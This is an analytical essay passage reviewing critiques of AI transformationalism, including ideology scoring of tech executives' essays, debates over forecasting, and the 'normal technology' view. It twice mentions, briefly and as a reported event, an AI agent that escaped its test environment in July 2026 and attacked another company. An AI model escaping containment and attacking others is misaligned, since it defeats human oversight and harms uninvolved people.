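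Brennan and Gebru also disagree about how people in these movements reason. Gebru recalled that someone told her after an effective altruism conference that even a tiny chance of a machine wiping out humanity made preventing it the most important work in the world. Brennan replies that hardly anyone has changed their life because of a one-in-a-billion chance, and that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon. Both accounts are probably accurate, since Bostrom published an argument of the kind Gebru heard, while Karnofsky based his grants on a much larger probability.

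Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, because someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This goes a little too far, since people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about how much unborn people count. But the dispute does depend partly on what AI will be able to do, and tracing where these ideas came from can't provide an estimate of that.

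The label is most useful for tracing money and friendships. Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz helped fund the leading AI companies, and their connections with the singularity movement are well documented. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. They say that engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose, but that nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. In July 2026, an AI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, which gave some support both to this argument and to Yudkowsky's two decades of warnings about uncontrolled machines.

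Critics still use the label mainly to argue about priorities. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a related complaint among AI ethics researchers, that rich people fear extinction because it is one of the few harms from AI they would not escape. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the idea to race and objects that existential risk researchers do not count harms to a particular group, such as Black people, as existential. A reader can agree that those harms deserve more attention and still think superintelligence is close.

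### Scoring the executives' essays

Pérez-Urbina tried to study ideology in a way others could check. He coined the term "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" for an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Its believers treat these problems as technical, look for a single fix, rank technology above other remedies and have an almost religious confidence in what it will do.

Pérez-Urbina set rules for choosing his texts so that he would not pick only quotations that suited him. He identified 19 people with great power over AI, including the heads of the leading companies and partners at venture capital firms. He then collected 32 of their essays, opinion articles and book chapters published since 2017, and chose two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. He left out Musk and Demis Hassabis because they had published nothing long enough.

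He marked individual sentences as supporting or opposing the doctrine, gave each type of sentence a weight of one or two, and adjusted the totals for length. If $P$ is the supporting score per 1,000 words and $N$ the opposing one, then

$$\text{adherence} = P - N, \qquad \text{balance} = \frac{\min(P, N)}{P + N}$$

A text with $P = 10$ and $N = 5$ has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. The balance is 0 when a text is completely one-sided and 0.5 when the two scores are equal.

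The results show that industry leaders differ in how far they support the doctrine. Andreessen's two texts were overwhelmingly in favour of it, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety rules leaned heavily against it. Pérez-Urbina classed Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign" optimism because it says that good outcomes depend on human choices, but put Altman's "The Intelligence Age" among the strongest expressions of the doctrine. Barkett had earlier found the same four rhetorical moves in both essays, so the conclusions depend a good deal on the method of reading.

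The scoring has its own bias. If a 1,000-word essay admits two risks and proposes a technical remedy for each, the admissions count one point each against the doctrine and the remedies count two points each for it, so the adherence score is $4 - 2 = 2$. If the writer instead proposes a law for each risk, the laws count two points each against the doctrine, and the score is $0 - 6 = -6$. An engineer who suggests a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI therefore counts as a believer in technological supremacy, even if the suggestion is good. Rebutting a worry also counts in favour of the doctrine, whether or not the rebuttal is correct.

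Pérez-Urbina found that in 13 of the 14 texts, the writer admitted a risk and then moved on to manage it or explain it away. The exception was Andreessen, who admitted no risk in his manifesto. But the pattern is so common that it can't distinguish a sincere warning from a token one. It appears even in Amodei's safety remarks, the most critical text in the collection.

Pérez-Urbina also reports that five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine over time. This is weak evidence of a trend, because if each had been equally likely to move either way, five or more would have moved towards it 23% of the time. In one case, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, published an article in 2020 on why AI needs regulation. In February 2025, when governments were competing for AI investment and the new American administration wanted to talk about opportunity, he wrote about "a golden age of innovation".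 Pérez-Urbina allows that the occasion and audience may explain such differences. If so, they are good evidence that the mood of a period affects what forecasters stress, but not of what forecasters believe.

### Fisher and Severini's three questions

Fisher and Severini think the dispute is mostly about history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't, with a strong and a weak version of each. Vinge was a strong transformationalist because he thought the outcome inevitable. Bostrom is a weak one because he made it depend on continued technological progress and on superintelligence being possible. Modis, a weak skeptic, believes in long-range forecasting but prefers a different curve. The philosopher Margaret Boden, a strong skeptic, thought such long-range forecasts hardly worth making.

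In their account, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, at least by assumption, and science can't prove any of the answers:

- Can people build an intelligence that isn't biological, and would they recognize it?
- How far back and how far ahead should a technological forecast look?
- Will innovation speed up, keep a steady pace or stall?

The events of 2026 have made the first question less important than it seemed in January 2025, when Fisher and Severini wrote. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer running a program does not understand anything. He may be right, but AI has still proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. An intelligence explosion requires machines that do research well, whether or not they understand it.

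They also cite a more practical doubt from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He argued that when nobody can say clearly what a good result is, AI has to learn by copying people and so won't outperform them. His argument has held up fairly well, since AI still does best where a computer can check the answer.

The second question fits the quarrel between Kurzweil and Modis, who both drew curves through events stretching back billions of years. It fits recent forecasts less well, because a person can make or reject them without any theory of human history. METR's measurements go back only to 2019, and *AI 2027* made predictions month by month, so its authors could discover within a year that they had predicted progress too fast.

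The third question is still open. Fisher and Severini rely partly on a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which estimated that research productivity, the progress a given amount of research produces, halves about every 13 years. Fisher and Severini suggest that this may point to a slowdown. But the pace of progress is productivity multiplied by effort, so the finding is compatible with all three futures. The table assumes that productivity keeps halving every 13 years.

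| Yearly growth in research effort | Pace of progress after 13 years | Future it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | half as fast | stagnation |
| 5.5% | unchanged | steady state |
| 20% | 5.3 times as fast | singularity |

If research productivity falls because researchers find the easiest ideas first, faster research will use those ideas up sooner, and the last row is too optimistic. The outcome still depends largely on how much research AI can add, which is a technical question and partly measurable.

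Their thesis therefore described the debate well until about 2023 but has become less accurate since. Beliefs about history still affect whether people expect society to change beyond recognition if AI does most programming, because no company can test that in advance.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, addressed that step in a long essay, "AI as Normal Technology". Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they meant that people would remain in control of AI and that its effects would take decades. They still considered it important, and compared it with electricity.

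They distinguished inventing a method from building products on it, and both from the slow process by which organizations learn to use those products. Electric power is their best example. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

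Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. American hospitals had adopted a program to detect sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, and a later study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished how many people use AI from how much they use it. By August 2024 about 40% of American adults had tried generative AI, but it took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

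So far the economy has behaved much as they expected. AI made extraordinary progress in 2026, but American productivity grew at a normal rate. Someone who knew only about the mathematical proofs would probably have guessed that productivity grew much faster.

But slow adoption protects against an intelligence explosion less than it seems to, because only a few AI companies have to adopt AI for one to begin, not hospitals and factories. Those companies' employees are probably the fastest adopters in the world, and AI already writes most of their code. The delays that matter there are the time an experiment takes and AI's poor judgement about what to try, and we can learn little about either from the history of the dynamo. A dangerous AI can also do harm before it is widely adopted. The agent that escaped in July 2026 attacked a company that had not chosen to use it.

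The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree mainly about when, or whether, it will arrive.

### The critics' own moods and institutions

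Critics' views also reflected their circumstances. Porter first wrote about Kurzweil in 2013 and returned to the subject in 2020, a few months into the isolation of the coronavirus pandemic and about two years before ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that the pandemic had shown how fragile human control over nature is, and that Kurzweil's future now seemed even more distant, though no evidence about computers had prompted the change.

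Some critics are open about their personal reasons for caring. Torres was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that people once on the fringe now controlled so much of the money in AI that they were almost preventing her from doing her job. These experiences gave both critics knowledge that most outsiders lack, and also a grievance. Torres has also made an alarming forecast, quoted by Brennan, that if technology keeps advancing at its present rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if".

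Technical dismissals can go out of date as quickly as predictions do. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, wrote that every existing AI system was "undoubtedly" limited to its own domain, and that language models produce variations on a statistical average of their texts. But language models have proved theorems that no mathematician could prove, which they could not have done by averaging what mathematicians had already written. Rehak also quotes Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 complaint about constant reports that computers could play chess, translate languages and recognize patterns, and would soon take people's jobs. Dreyfus was right that the reports were premature, but computers now do the first three very well. Rehak also argues that when an AI system misleads someone, the company that deployed it should answer for it, and this point has lasted better.

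Professional incentives also differ between the two sides. A company that takes superhuman AI seriously can raise money by saying so, whereas for many years an academic who did the same mainly risked ridicule. Fisher and Severini, who work in a university department of government, want more philosophers, historians and political theorists to join the debate. They admit that scholars in the humanities and social sciences are partly to blame for the debate's poor quality, because those scholars were indifferent to questions about the very long run of history and left them to enthusiasts.
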